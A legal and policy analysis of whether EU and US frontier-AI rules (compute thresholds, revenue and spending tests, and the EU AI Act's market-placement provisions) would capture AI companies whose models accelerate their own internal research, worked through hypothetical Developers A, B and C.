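A training run at this rate would pass the European threshold in eight days and the American one in eleven weeks. A year of inference at the same rate adds nothing to the model's training compute, because running a model does not change its parameters. The example assumes that the chips do nothing else all year. With a tenth as many chips, or the same chips for a tenth of the time, the total would still be 4.7 × 10^25, well above the European threshold.

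*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI after training, says the existing thresholds do not address inference. They do not count inference toward the total for the model that performs it, but the European rules do count some inference toward the next model. If agents write non-public training data for a successor, the operations they use to do so count toward the successor's total. In the example above, about 2 percent of the year's inference would take the successor past 10^25 operations before its own training began. The American texts do not mention synthetic data. They count computing "for the original training run", in the FRONTIER Act's words, and it is unclear whether a court would read that to include generating the data.

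Agents also write code, run experiments and find better training methods, and it is uncertain how European rules treat this work. The Commission excludes exploratory research if it benefits the model only through lessons that humans learn. If an agent learns the lesson and writes the improvement into the training code, then on a literal reading the exclusion does not apply. Under the general rule, the compute used for this automated research would then count toward the threshold.

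The Commission probably did not intend this. The phrase seems to separate research that teaches staff something from work that directly shapes a model's data or parameters, and it appears in a list of examples that the Commission says may change as technology evolves. A literal reading would also be hard to apply, because an agent's discovery may improve every model the company builds afterwards, and someone would have to decide how much of the agent's compute to count towards each. Still, the literal reading would matter for an efficient successor whose own training took less than 10^25 operations.

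There is a reasonable case for leaving inference out of the threshold, since the threshold is a proxy for what a model can do and a thousand copies of a model have the same parameters as one. Ansari would answer that capability also depends on inference, because a model often does better when it makes many attempts at a problem or reasons for longer. Either way, the amount of research a company gets from its models depends heavily on how much it runs them, which training compute does not measure. A duty based on inference compute would need its own threshold.

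### When the same capability takes less compute

Algorithmic efficiency improves when researchers find ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations. If efficiency grows by a factor g in a normal year, and research runs at a times its normal pace, then after t years the compute needed for a given capability is

C = C₀ / g^(a × t)

where C₀ is the compute it needed at the start. Take a capability that costs 10^26 operations today, and suppose that efficiency normally triples in a year. A year later the capability costs about 3.3 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold but above the European one. If research runs four times as fast, one year brings four years' worth of tripling, a factor of 81. The capability then costs about 1.2 × 10^24, roughly an eighth of the European threshold.

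The result depends heavily on g. Cunningham and colleagues use a rate of roughly three in their own model and cite estimates from 3.5 to 10 for the whole process of building a model. The table gives the compute needed after one year for a capability that first took 10^26 operations.

| Normal yearly gain in efficiency | Research at normal pace | Twice the pace | Four times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
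| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 3.5 times | 2.9 × 10^25 | 8.2 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^23 |
| 10 times | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^22 |

Compute thresholds become somewhat less effective over time even if research never speeds up. At the lowest rate in the table and the normal pace of research, the compute needed for a given capability falls from the American threshold to the European one in about two years and one month. At four times that pace, it takes about six months. Acceleration therefore weakens the thresholds sooner, perhaps before anyone has noticed that the pace has changed.

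The calculation assumes that a fourfold rise in the pace of research produces a fourfold rise in the pace of efficiency gains. If experiments must wait for chips, the gain will be smaller, and the middle column may be the better guide. The calculation also assumes that improvements do not become harder to find during the year, and that they help with the particular capability as much as they help on average. A method that reduces the compute needed to train a model for general conversation may do less for its ability to design a pathogen. These assumptions are strong, but the capability falls below the American threshold in all nine cells of the table, so they would have to fail badly to keep it above.

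Developers also tend to use efficiency gains to build better models rather than to build the same model with less compute. Kumar and Manning report that training compute for frontier models has grown about four to five times a year over the past decade, while researchers were also improving the algorithms. The leading developers are therefore likely to stay above the thresholds. The models that fall below them use less compute but have abilities that only the largest models used to have. They may come from a smaller company that has learned the new methods or from a leading developer itself.

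In the second case, the American company that made the discovery is still a frontier developer because it has already trained a frontier model. But the frontier framework that the FRONTIER Act requires, a published plan for managing catastrophic risk, only has to cover the company's frontier models. A successor trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would not be one, even if it were the company's most capable model.

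In *Beyond FLOPs*, the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn expect efficiency gains to make the present thresholds obsolete. They cite new model designs such as Google DeepMind's Griffin, which performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as much text. Such examples show that efficiency can improve in jumps as well as steadily each year, but not that a model trained with little compute can match the frontier of its time, since the developers of the largest models can adopt the same designs. A threshold is more likely to fail when a company keeps such a discovery secret, because its small model may then be ahead of everyone else's large ones.

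### Compute as a first filter

Some defenders of compute thresholds want them used only as a first filter, to select models for closer scrutiny such as evaluations and reports. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, takes this view. It acknowledges that algorithmic innovation could greatly reduce the compute an advanced model needs, and calls for a mechanism to update the threshold.

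Compute is unusually well suited to setting a threshold because developers cannot train a large model without it, they can estimate it in advance, and others can verify it afterwards. Training at the frontier costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies without a separate exemption. The European Commission notes that training compute combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data in one number. For many language models, it is approximately six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one at present, and says it will keep looking for alternatives.

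Ansari criticizes training thresholds but considers them useful for picking out models that may be highly capable. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, also critics, accept that developers need clear criteria. They report that Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" while warning that some powerful models might fall outside it.

The filter defence is a good answer to the complaint that compute does not measure research acceleration. A compute threshold only has to select the right companies, because other duties can then respond to what happens inside them. At present it does this well for the largest developers, who train the largest models. But the law's response to acceleration then depends entirely on those other duties, which apply only to companies and models above the threshold. As compute requirements fall, capable models can be trained below the threshold,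 where they never receive the closer scrutiny meant to correct the filter's errors.

### Raising and lowering the thresholds

So far, regulators have mostly had to worry about thresholds covering too many models rather than too few. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 operations and two above 10^26. They forecast the following totals for the end of 2028.

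| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The forecast projects the world's supply of AI compute, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in the central case, and divides it among models of different sizes in the proportions of 2017 to 2023. The totals are not counts of regulated models because, for example, some of the models will never be available in the jurisdiction concerned, and companies that modify a model could also acquire duties. The forecast covers only released models, so it cannot show how many models companies will keep for internal use.

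If the forecast is roughly right, thresholds meant for a handful of leading companies will catch dozens of models that are no longer near the frontier, and regulators will be under pressure to raise them. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold in the coming months, and that experts and governments had urged the Commission to update it. The Commission had not committed to a change. Two months earlier, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) had listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year, based on an internal note that the news service MLex had seen.

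The Commission can raise or lower the European threshold by a delegated act (a form of secondary legislation). Recital 111 of the AI Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) calls for adjusting the "initial threshold" as algorithms and hardware improve, and for supplementing it with benchmarks. Better hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, because more developers can afford 10^25 operations. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it if the aim is to cover every model with a given dangerous ability. If the aim is to cover the most advanced models, as the European definition suggests, the threshold can rise as the frontier advances, and the presumption will stop covering models with only older abilities.

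The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, lets the responsible official, an under secretary of commerce, raise its thresholds but not lower them. This is hard to reconcile with the bill's instruction to set thresholds that cover models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. The official must also take advances in algorithmic efficiency into account and review the thresholds at least every two years. If training a model with catastrophic potential came to need only 5 × 10^25 operations, the criteria would call for a lower threshold, but the official could not set one without Congress.

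A one-way rule offers companies some certainty, because no official can bring a small developer under the law by lowering the threshold. It makes most sense if the main risk is covering too many companies as compute gets cheaper. The review period is another weakness. At the normal pace, with efficiency tripling each year, the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of nine in two years. At four times that pace, it falls by a factor of more than 6,500.

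California and New York have left more room for changes to their laws. California's Department of Technology can recommend changes to the definition of a frontier model by January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe the department's assessment of the definition as a requirement, while Gluck describes the recommendations as optional. New York's regulator can make rules on how the state's law works in practice, but it is less clear whether that authority covers the 10^26 figure.

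A relative threshold would not need constant revision. Kumar and Manning consider one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and forecast that it would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This would keep the regulator's workload steady. But to know whether the law covered its own model, a developer would need to know the size of the largest run, which a rival might be keeping secret. Models would also fall out of coverage as the largest runs grew, without becoming any safer. And a company that made its research more efficient without a larger training run would not move the threshold.

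### Developers A, B and C

Developer A is above every threshold, so compute alone brings it within all four regimes. Its research could run four times as fast without changing that. If A began new models more often as a result, it could have to notify the European Commission more often, because each pre-training run above 10^25 needs its own notification. But the Commission treats later development by the same company as part of the same model, so A could greatly improve a model it had already reported without having to notify the Commission again.

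Developer B has no revenue and no customers, but it has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. On compute alone, B is a frontier developer under the American definitions, and its model is at thirty times the European threshold. The strong reading of the critique, that the law never binds the developer, therefore fails for B under this trigger. B can escape a law's duties only through another condition, such as a revenue test or a requirement that the model be placed on the market. The weaker reading still holds, because the compute count does not change when B's only model starts to speed up B's research.

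Developer C is the hardest case. Its best model took 6 × 10^25 operations, six times the European threshold but only 60 percent of the American one, so the American definitions don't cover C even while that model does its research. Suppose C's research runs at four times the normal pace for a year, and C then trains a successor with the same compute. Under the assumptions above, the successor would be as capable as a model trained with about 4.9 × 10^27 operations a year earlier, nearly fifty times the American threshold. C would still not be a frontier developer under the American definitions. If C instead built a model only as capable as its present one, training would take about 7 × 10^23 operations, and the European presumption would not apply to that model either.

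C may soon fall within the American definitions, since a training run two-thirds larger than its last would take it over the threshold. At the rate frontier training runs have grown, that increase would take about four months. C would then be covered because it had bought or rented more compute, whether or not its research had sped up.

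## Revenue and spending tests

Under the American laws, training compute determines which companies are frontier developers, and their finances determine how many duties they have. The state statutes use revenue, while the federal bills of 2026 combine revenue with spending, either on AI development in general or on training a particular system.

### The tests

California and New York classify a frontier developer as "large" if its gross revenue, including that of affiliates (companies under the same control), exceeds $500 million a year. The test in Illinois's SB 315 is probably similar. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the Great American AI Act, the federal discussion draft of June 2026, largely matched the state laws' definitions of a large frontier developer. The draft also used a $500 million threshold, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*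 (Hendrix, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets both a revenue test and a spending test for large frontier developers. Over the preceding 36 months, the company and its affiliates must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer needs more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

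The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful AI systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), the bill applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices. If a company offers the system to others, the bill applies only if the company also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

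| Law or bill | Revenue | Spending | Period | Effect of passing the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Over $500 million | No test | Preceding calendar year | Heavier duties |
| RAISE Act | Over $500 million | No test | One year | Heavier duties |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion on AI development | Preceding 36 months, recalculated monthly | Heavier duties |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion on AI development | Same | Ongoing assessment by a licensed outside body |
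| AI Kill Switch Act | At least $500 million from the system | Over $100 million to train the system | Previous year, for revenue | All of the act's duties |

Representative Lori Trahan, a lead sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, released a summary of a revised version on November 19, 2026. Broadband Breakfast reports that the revision would preserve state laws that offer more protection, while the July version would override many of them. Its report mentions no change to the revenue or spending figures. The text of the revised bill had not appeared by November 26, so the July figures are the latest available in bill text.

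### How the figures arose

California began with a cost test in SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. In his veto message, he objected to a focus on "only the most expensive and large-scale models" because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

Its successor, SB 53, at first used compute alone. In July 2025, a state assembly committee added a $100 million revenue test. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for the committee's hearing, says the test was meant to avoid overburdening startups and notes that Anthropic had recently mentioned the same figure when describing its own transparency proposal. The analysis also presents the test as a response to the California report's warning that compute alone is an imperfect basis for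 deciding whom to regulate. But adding a second condition can only reduce the number of companies covered, so the revenue test does not bring in a dangerous developer below the compute threshold.

By September the figure had risen fivefold, to $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a new analysis with the same title as the earlier one, lists the increase among several changes that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. For a laboratory without revenue, however, the September version was stricter. The July version imposed duties only on "large developers", which excluded companies with no sales. The September version added a lower tier, with a few duties for all developers above the compute threshold, whatever their revenue.

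New York's legislature originally passed the RAISE Act with a test based on a developer's spending on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's law, partly by replacing the spending test with a revenue test. A laboratory that had paid for very large training runs but sold nothing could have qualified as a large developer under the original test, but no longer can.

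The federal bill moved in the opposite direction between June and July 2026. The FRONTIER Act dropped the Great American AI Act's revenue condition for the basic tier and lowered the heavier tier's revenue threshold to $50 million over three years. That averages less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of the state figure.

### What revenue is good for

A revenue test suits a law meant to spare small firms. A company knows on January 1 whether its revenue passed $500 million in the year just ended, and that figure roughly indicates whether it can afford lawyers and safety staff.

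The compute threshold already exempts most small companies. At the chip speed used in the previous section, 10^26 operations take about 93 million chip-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, one training run would cost about $185 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. A company that can raise that much can afford to write a safety framework. At present, adding a revenue test to the compute threshold mostly exempts companies that have plenty of capital but little revenue.

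The test will be more useful as computing gets cheaper. If the price of an operation fell by half every two years, the same run would cost about $23 million after six years, and some small companies might attempt it. Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 81 released models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028 also suggests that there will be more models for a second filter to screen. But a spending test would also exempt companies that could exceed the compute threshold on a small budget only because computing had become cheap.

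### What revenue misses

Revenue measures what customers paid for models that a company has already released, not the work that leads to the next model. The company's research could therefore triple in speed without increasing its sales until it has something new to sell. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so a laboratory that raises $2 billion by selling its own shares can spend that money without having sold anything to customers.

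A company could also take chips that earn revenue from serving customers and use them to run research agents. If the agents become productive enough, a company with patient investors might move half its chips this way. Its revenue would then fall just as its research accelerated. Most companies will probably not go that far, since they need the income and don't want to lose customers to rivals. But a regulator that relies on revenue could still miss the acceleration.

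The test is also slow. Suppose a laboratory with a frontier model starts selling access in July 2027 and earns $80 million a month. By the end of December it has earned $480 million, slightly too little to meet California's test, so it isn't a large developer at any point in 2028, even though it sells $960 million of access that year. It becomes one on January 1, 2029, 18 months after it started selling access. If its research runs at four times the normal pace, it does six years' worth of research in those 18 months.

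The FRONTIER Act would respond much faster because it adds up 36 months of revenue and recalculates the total on the first of every month. The same laboratory would pass $50 million within its first month of sales and, if it had already spent $1 billion, would become a large developer on August 1, 2027. It still could not become one before its first sale. After the act's first year in force, a company would have 90 days from becoming a large developer to publish its framework.

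### Developer B under each test

Developer B has a frontier model and no revenue, so it is a frontier developer but not a large one under California law and the FRONTIER Act. The same is true in New York if B develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in the state. B's $3 billion in spending is three times the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold, but B still falls outside the heavier tier because it doesn't meet the revenue condition.

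| Law or bill | Duties that remain for B | Duties B escapes |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days; make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk; respect whistleblower protections; publish a basic transparency report if it releases a model | Publish and follow a safety framework; send quarterly summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use; summarise risk assessments in transparency reports; provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns |
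| RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; publish a transparency report if it releases a model | Publish and follow a safety framework; send quarterly summaries on internal use; register and name its main owners |
| FRONTIER Act | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; publish an accurate transparency report if it releases a model | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo an annual independent audit; send quarterly summaries on internal use; register and name its main owners |
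| AI Kill Switch Act | None | All |

B has no plans to release its model, so it never has to publish the transparency reports. Its main duty under the first three laws is to report an incident after it happens. Faster research is not an incident, so B would not have to tell anyone about it.

According to Gluck, California's attorney general can seek the civil penalty of up to $1 million only from large frontier developers, so although B would have to report an incident, it would not face that penalty for failing to report. Under the FRONTIER Act, any frontier developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, and each day that a violation continued would count as a separate violation.

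California's whistleblower protections might be more useful. They cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such an employee at B who had reasonable cause to believe that its research posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk could tell the attorney general, and B could not lawfully retaliate. But B has no duty to maintain a safety framework, so it may employ very few such people, or none.

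Developer B also escapes registration duties that would be especially informative in its case. New York and the FRONTIER Act require a privately held large developer to name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. B could be almost unknown to anyone but its investors, whereas Developer A's existence and business are already public.

The strong reading of the critique therefore fails for B under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act, although B has few duties under them. The strong reading holds under the AI Kill Switch Act because B offers its system to nobody and earns nothing from it. B does exceed that bill's cost threshold. At the illustrative price of $2 an hour, its training run of 3 × 10^26 operations cost about $556 million, more than five times the threshold.

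The same bill could miss the newest models of much richer companies, because its revenue test applies to the system. If "system" means a particular model, even Developer A's latest release would have no revenue from the previous year, so the bill would not cover it until it had a year of sales. If the word means a product that A keeps improving, revenue from earlier versions would count. Under either reading, the bill would not cover a model that A uses only for its own research.

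The FRONTIER Act's list of definitions doesn't include "gross revenues", so it is unclear whether B's interest income would count. If B kept an average of $500 million in the bank at 4 percent interest, it would earn $20 million a year, or $60 million over 36 months. This interest probably would not count, because accountants usually record interest separately from sales. If it did, it would make B a large frontier developer.

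### How many companies are like B

One objection is that lawmakers should not design a statute around a company like B, which may not exist. Hendrix lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies that the June draft's $500 million test would have captured. Leading AI research companies are likely to meet such a test because frontier research is expensive and sales help to pay for it.

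There is little evidence that revenue tests exclude an important company today. The closest real example is Safe Superintelligence, the company behind the "Ilya loophole", which has disclosed few details of its work. Its high valuation shows that investors will fund a laboratory with little to sell, but not that the laboratory has trained a model above 10^26 operations. If it hasn't, it isn't a frontier developer whatever its revenue, so the revenue test makes no difference.

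Counting affiliates also closes part of the gap. A laboratory without customers would be a large developer if it belonged to a group with enough revenue from any business, such as search advertising or cars. But a laboratory funded by investment usually has several investors, none of whom controls it, so their revenue doesn't count. The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate may also be too narrow, because it refers only to control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it omits a parent company that owns the laboratory directly. A court would probably resist that reading, but the sponsors could avoid the question by adding the words "directly or".

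The reply describes 2026 well but is weaker as a defence of the revenue condition, because the companies in Hendrix's list would count as large developers even without it. Removing the condition does no harm if there are no companies like B, and if there are a few, they are rich enough to bear the duties. Even if the reply is correct, the weaker reading of the critique still holds, because no rise in Developer A's revenue, or in the pace of its research, would move it into a heavier tier.

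### Making spending enough by itself

The simplest way to fix the FRONTIER Act would be to delete the revenue condition from its definition of a large developer and keep the $1 billion spending condition. B would then have to publish a framework, register, hire an independent auditor and report on its internal use. The only other companies affected would be frontier developers that had spent $1 billion in three years and had revenue of $50 million or less.

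Changing "both" to "either" would also catch B, but it would cover a frontier developer with $51 million of revenue over three years and modest spending, the sort of company that lawmakers wanted to spare. California and New York could instead keep their revenue test and add a spending test, with the heavier tier applying to developers that meet either one.

The main drawback of a spending test is that spending is harder to measure than revenue. The FRONTIER Act defines AI-related development expenditures as amounts "paid or incurred" for developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, regardless of how the company accounts for them. This prevents a company from reducing its total by spreading the cost of its chips over several years. But if a chip serves customers by day and runs experiments at night, someone still has to decide how much of its price counts as research spending.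 It is also unclear how to value researchers' stock pay, or computing power that an investor supplies in exchange for shares.

These problems matter most near the threshold. B is at three times the $1 billion threshold, and no plausible accounting choice would bring it below. A laboratory at $900 million might have a real dispute with the regulator, but the regulator might not know about it, because the bill's registration statement contains no spending figure and only companies that consider themselves large would file it. Requiring an annual spending return from every frontier developer would help, and the burden would be small because there are few such developers.

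The threshold could also become outdated. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) confirms that the under secretary could raise the revenue and spending thresholds by rule. As with compute, the July text gives no power to lower them. Raising them makes sense to account for inflation, but they would need to fall if AI made research cheaper. If agents could do for $300 million what used to cost $1 billion, a company could run the kind of research programme the bill was meant to cover and stay well below the spending threshold.

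### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and regulate the company rather than the model, with spending on AI research as a possible trigger. Governments already regulate banks this way. Supervisors examine a bank's capital and management as a whole, and the size of its latest loan does not determine whether it is supervised.

There is a good case for attaching the duty to the company here too, because research acceleration happens across a company's whole programme. Several models may contribute to it, along with the company's staff, chips and secret methods. The duty would also still apply if the company learned to train a better model with less compute, which is the example Ball and Ramakrishnan use to argue against compute thresholds.

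The FRONTIER Act applies its revenue and spending tests to the company, but only if the company has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. Developer C has not, so neither the bill nor the state statutes cover it, however much it earns or spends. A law whose only condition was spending on AI research would cover C if C had spent $1 billion in three years, but no current American test works this way.

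But a test of AI spending alone would cover too many companies. A carmaker developing self-driving software, a bank building fraud detection and a drug company training protein models could each spend $1 billion on AI without working on general-purpose models. Lawmakers could count only spending on general-purpose models, although companies would then have to separate that spending from the rest. Lawmakers could also keep a compute condition at a lower level, such as the European figure of 10^25 operations, and use spending to exclude small companies. The law would then cover C and leave out the carmaker unless it had also trained a large general-purpose model.

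Company-level regulation has the opposite weakness to a compute threshold. It covers everything a big spender does but exempts small spenders, even one that has built a dangerous model cheaply. Research acceleration makes such models more likely, because it lowers the cost of reaching a given capability and the methods eventually spread. Regulating the largest companies would give the government a better view of where acceleration is likely to begin, but the government would still need another rule for the cheap models that follow.

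### Whether spending tracks acceleration

Spending is a more direct measure of research acceleration than revenue because it reflects what goes into the research. It also covers agents' work writing code and carrying out experiments, which training compute mostly leaves out because that work isn't training. The cost of running the agents is part of developing AI, so it would probably count under the FRONTIER Act's definition.

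Coding agents may add little to a company's total research spending. According to a chart that Willison reproduced, OpenAI's median researcher was using about $600 worth of coding agents a day in late August 2026, or $150,000 over 250 working days. If a laboratory had 1,000 researchers who averaged that amount, their agents would cost $150 million a year. That would raise spending by 15 percent at a company with an annual research budget of $1 billion. A pay rise or a delivery of new chips could easily have the same effect, so a regulator could not tell from the total what had caused the increase.

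Acceleration could also leave spending unchanged. Suppose Developer B spends $1 billion in each of three years, and in the third year its research runs at four times the old pace. Its 36-month total is $3 billion, the same as it would have been without the acceleration. Spending may well rise later, because investors will pay more for research that gets results faster, but that could take months and would depend on investors knowing about the acceleration.

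*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the tiers as based on the size of the developer, which total spending measures. The sponsors do not claim that the tiers track the pace of research. A change in how a company divides its budget would reveal more about that pace, but the bill's test does not measure it. If a company cut $200 million from salaries and spent the money on research agents, its total spending would stay the same.

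## Placing on the market under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to developers that place a model on the Union market. Unlike the American laws, they have no revenue or spending test. It is unclear whether a company places a model on the market if it keeps the model in-house and uses it for research. The answer depends on a few definitions and on a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs in the act's preamble.

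Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the rules on general-purpose models. The EU also amended the act in July, but the changes the firm lists mostly concern high-risk systems, sexual imagery and machinery, not the internal use of models.

### Models and systems

Under the act, a model is one component of an AI system, which also includes the software, tools and permissions that let people use the model. A chatbot is a system, and so is a research agent, which combines a model with access to a company's code and chips.

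A developer places a model or a system on the market when, as part of a commercial activity, it first supplies the product to be distributed or used in the Union, whether or not anyone pays. A developer puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use, either to someone else or "for own use in the Union", so a company can do this without having any customers. The act has no equivalent of this second trigger for models.

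Bringing a research agent under the act as a system would achieve little by itself. The act's heaviest duties on systems apply to high-risk uses, and Mayer Brown's list of these includes critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. An agent that writes training code doesn't obviously fall under any of them. The duties to evaluate a model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. For research acceleration, it therefore matters most whether a company that puts an agent into service internally also places the model inside it on the market.

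Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model and builds it into a coding agent. Two hundred engineers in Paris use the agent to develop a successor, and nobody outside the company has access to either model. Each relevant provision can be tested on this example.

### Article 2(1): whom the act covers

Article 2(1)(a) covers companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the Union market, or put AI systems into service there. In the example, the company supplied the agent to its own staff for its own use in the Union, so it seems to have put a system into service. The act's definition of a system does not require outside users. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary that Matteo Pistillo revised in May 2026, considers this a reasonable reading.

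Article 2(1) also covers anyone in the Union who uses a system under their own authority, which could include the engineers' employer. It also covers companies outside the Union if people inside it use the system's output. This could apply if the agent ran in California and the company sent its research results to Paris.

The case for covering the model is weaker. Lawmakers included "putting into service" for systems but not for models, which suggests that they did not intend to cover a company's own use of a model.

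Pistillo considers whether "placing on the market" might cover internal use. The Commission's handbook on product rules, the Blue Guide, describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. The EU's deforestation regulation also includes a trader's use of goods in its own business. By analogy, a company that gives a model to its staff in Paris might be supplying it for use on the Union market. Pistillo doubts that this reading fits the natural meaning of the words. The reading would also remove most of the difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service. The doubt seems justified, since lawmakers who use two terms in the same sentence normally mean two different things.

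Article 2(1) alone therefore probably covers the agent but not the model inside it. A company could also exploit the article's geographical limit by keeping its strongest model away from European staff. If all 200 engineers worked in California, the company would not be using the agent in the Union. The agent's output would arguably reach the Union once Europeans used a successor containing code that the agent wrote, but this would bring only the agent under the Act, and by then the successor would itself be on the market.

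### Article 2(6): scientific research

The act exempts a system or model if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which a company "specifically developed" it and put it into service. The words "specifically" and "sole" keep this exemption from covering every research agent at an AI company. The company must have built the system or model for scientific research and must use it for nothing else. A model that also drafts contracts for the legal department does not qualify, nor does one that the company trained to sell. Under Recital 25, any other system remains subject to the act even if someone uses it for research.

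A model built only to do AI research is a harder case. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt from the act's rules only until the company puts the resulting system or model into service or on the market. The act doesn't define either kind of research, so Pistillo looks for guidance in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes scaling up production and developing a substance further.

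Pistillo draws two tests from this, the scale of the research and its purpose. Training a model to have a hidden flaw in order to study whether safety training removes it would count as scientific. Reverse-engineering a model's internal computations probably would too. Finding ways to use chips more efficiently would be product-oriented, and by the same reasoning, so would building a more capable successor for sale.

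Scale is the weaker of the two tests because some scientific projects are very large. The ATLAS paper on the discovery of the Higgs boson lists about 3,000 authors. EU data protection law, another possible guide, does not mention scale and treats technological development and privately funded research as scientific. If a court followed data protection law instead of chemicals law, the exemption could cover much more of an AI company's work. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis, accepts that the Commission might include very large AI research projects in the exemption.

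The purpose of research can also be unclear at the start, because researchers may not know whether a general discovery about how neural networks learn will become the basis of a company's next product.

The exemption may also create a loophole because it covers "AI systems or AI models". A company could build an ordinary general-purpose model into an agent designed only for scientific research, then claim that the agent is exempt even though the model is not. Pistillo leaves open whether this claim would succeed. If it did, the company would have no covered system through which its model could count as being on the market. But the claim should fail for the engineers in Paris, because they are using the agent to develop a product.

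### Article 2(8): activity before release

Under Article 2(8), the act does not apply to research, testing or development of a system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. In the example, this exempts the engineers' work on the successor, which nobody has yet released or used, but not necessarily their use of the agent. Pistillo argues that Article 2(8) covers research on a system before its first use, not research done with the system afterwards. Recital 25 supports this reading, since a company must comply with the act once it puts a system resulting from exempt research into service.

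In practice, it is hard to tell when testing ends and use begins. Anthropic has said that late in training it gave staff several unfinished versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for "provisional internal use and evaluation", and that more and more people used them over time. The staff were presumably testing those versions and using them for work at the same time. A company that wanted to delay its duties could describe months of productive use as an extended test, and a regulator would need internal records to show otherwise.

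### Article 3: what a general-purpose model is

A company's best argument from the Act's articles rests on the definition of a general-purpose model. *General-purpose AI models*, a page by the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the definition as excluding models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The company in the example uses its model for development and has no customers for it. If the model is not legally a general-purpose model, it cannot be one with systemic risk either, however much compute went into it.

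In the EU AI Act's exclusion, a model "used for research" could mean one that researchers are studying or one they are using to study something else. The word "prototyping" suggests the first meaning, because a prototype is itself under development. If that is right, the exclusion covers an experimental model but not a finished one that helps build its successor.

The exclusion also ends when the company places the model on the market, so it can't be used to determine when placement occurs. If building the model into an internal agent counts as placing it on the market, the exclusion ends once the agent goes into service. Otherwise, it lasts until the company releases the model, which it may never do.

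### Recital 97: internal systems and internal processes

Recital 97 contains the best support for covering the model, but also an exception that might exclude it. Under the recital, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. In the example, putting the agent into service in Paris would be enough. Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than stretching the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market". The argument would also apply to most internal research, because a model needs tools and access to do much useful work.

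Under the exception, the duties for models do not apply if a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties. The use must also not affect people's rights.

It is unclear whether developing a successor is essential for providing a product. On a narrow reading, "essential" covers only what keeps the present service running. If the engineers in Paris lost their agent, customers could still use the company's existing chatbot. On a broader reading, an AI company sells a series of improving models, and its research is part of providing them.

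On the broader reading, the agent's share of the work matters. A company could easily manage without an agent that fixes a few bugs a week, but an agent would be harder to call inessential if it wrote more than 80 percent of the company's new code, the share Anthropic reported for Claude in May 2026. A rising automation share could therefore bring a model within the act even if research had not become any faster. But the recital gives no percentage threshold, so a company would have trouble applying the test to itself.

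### What the Commission has said

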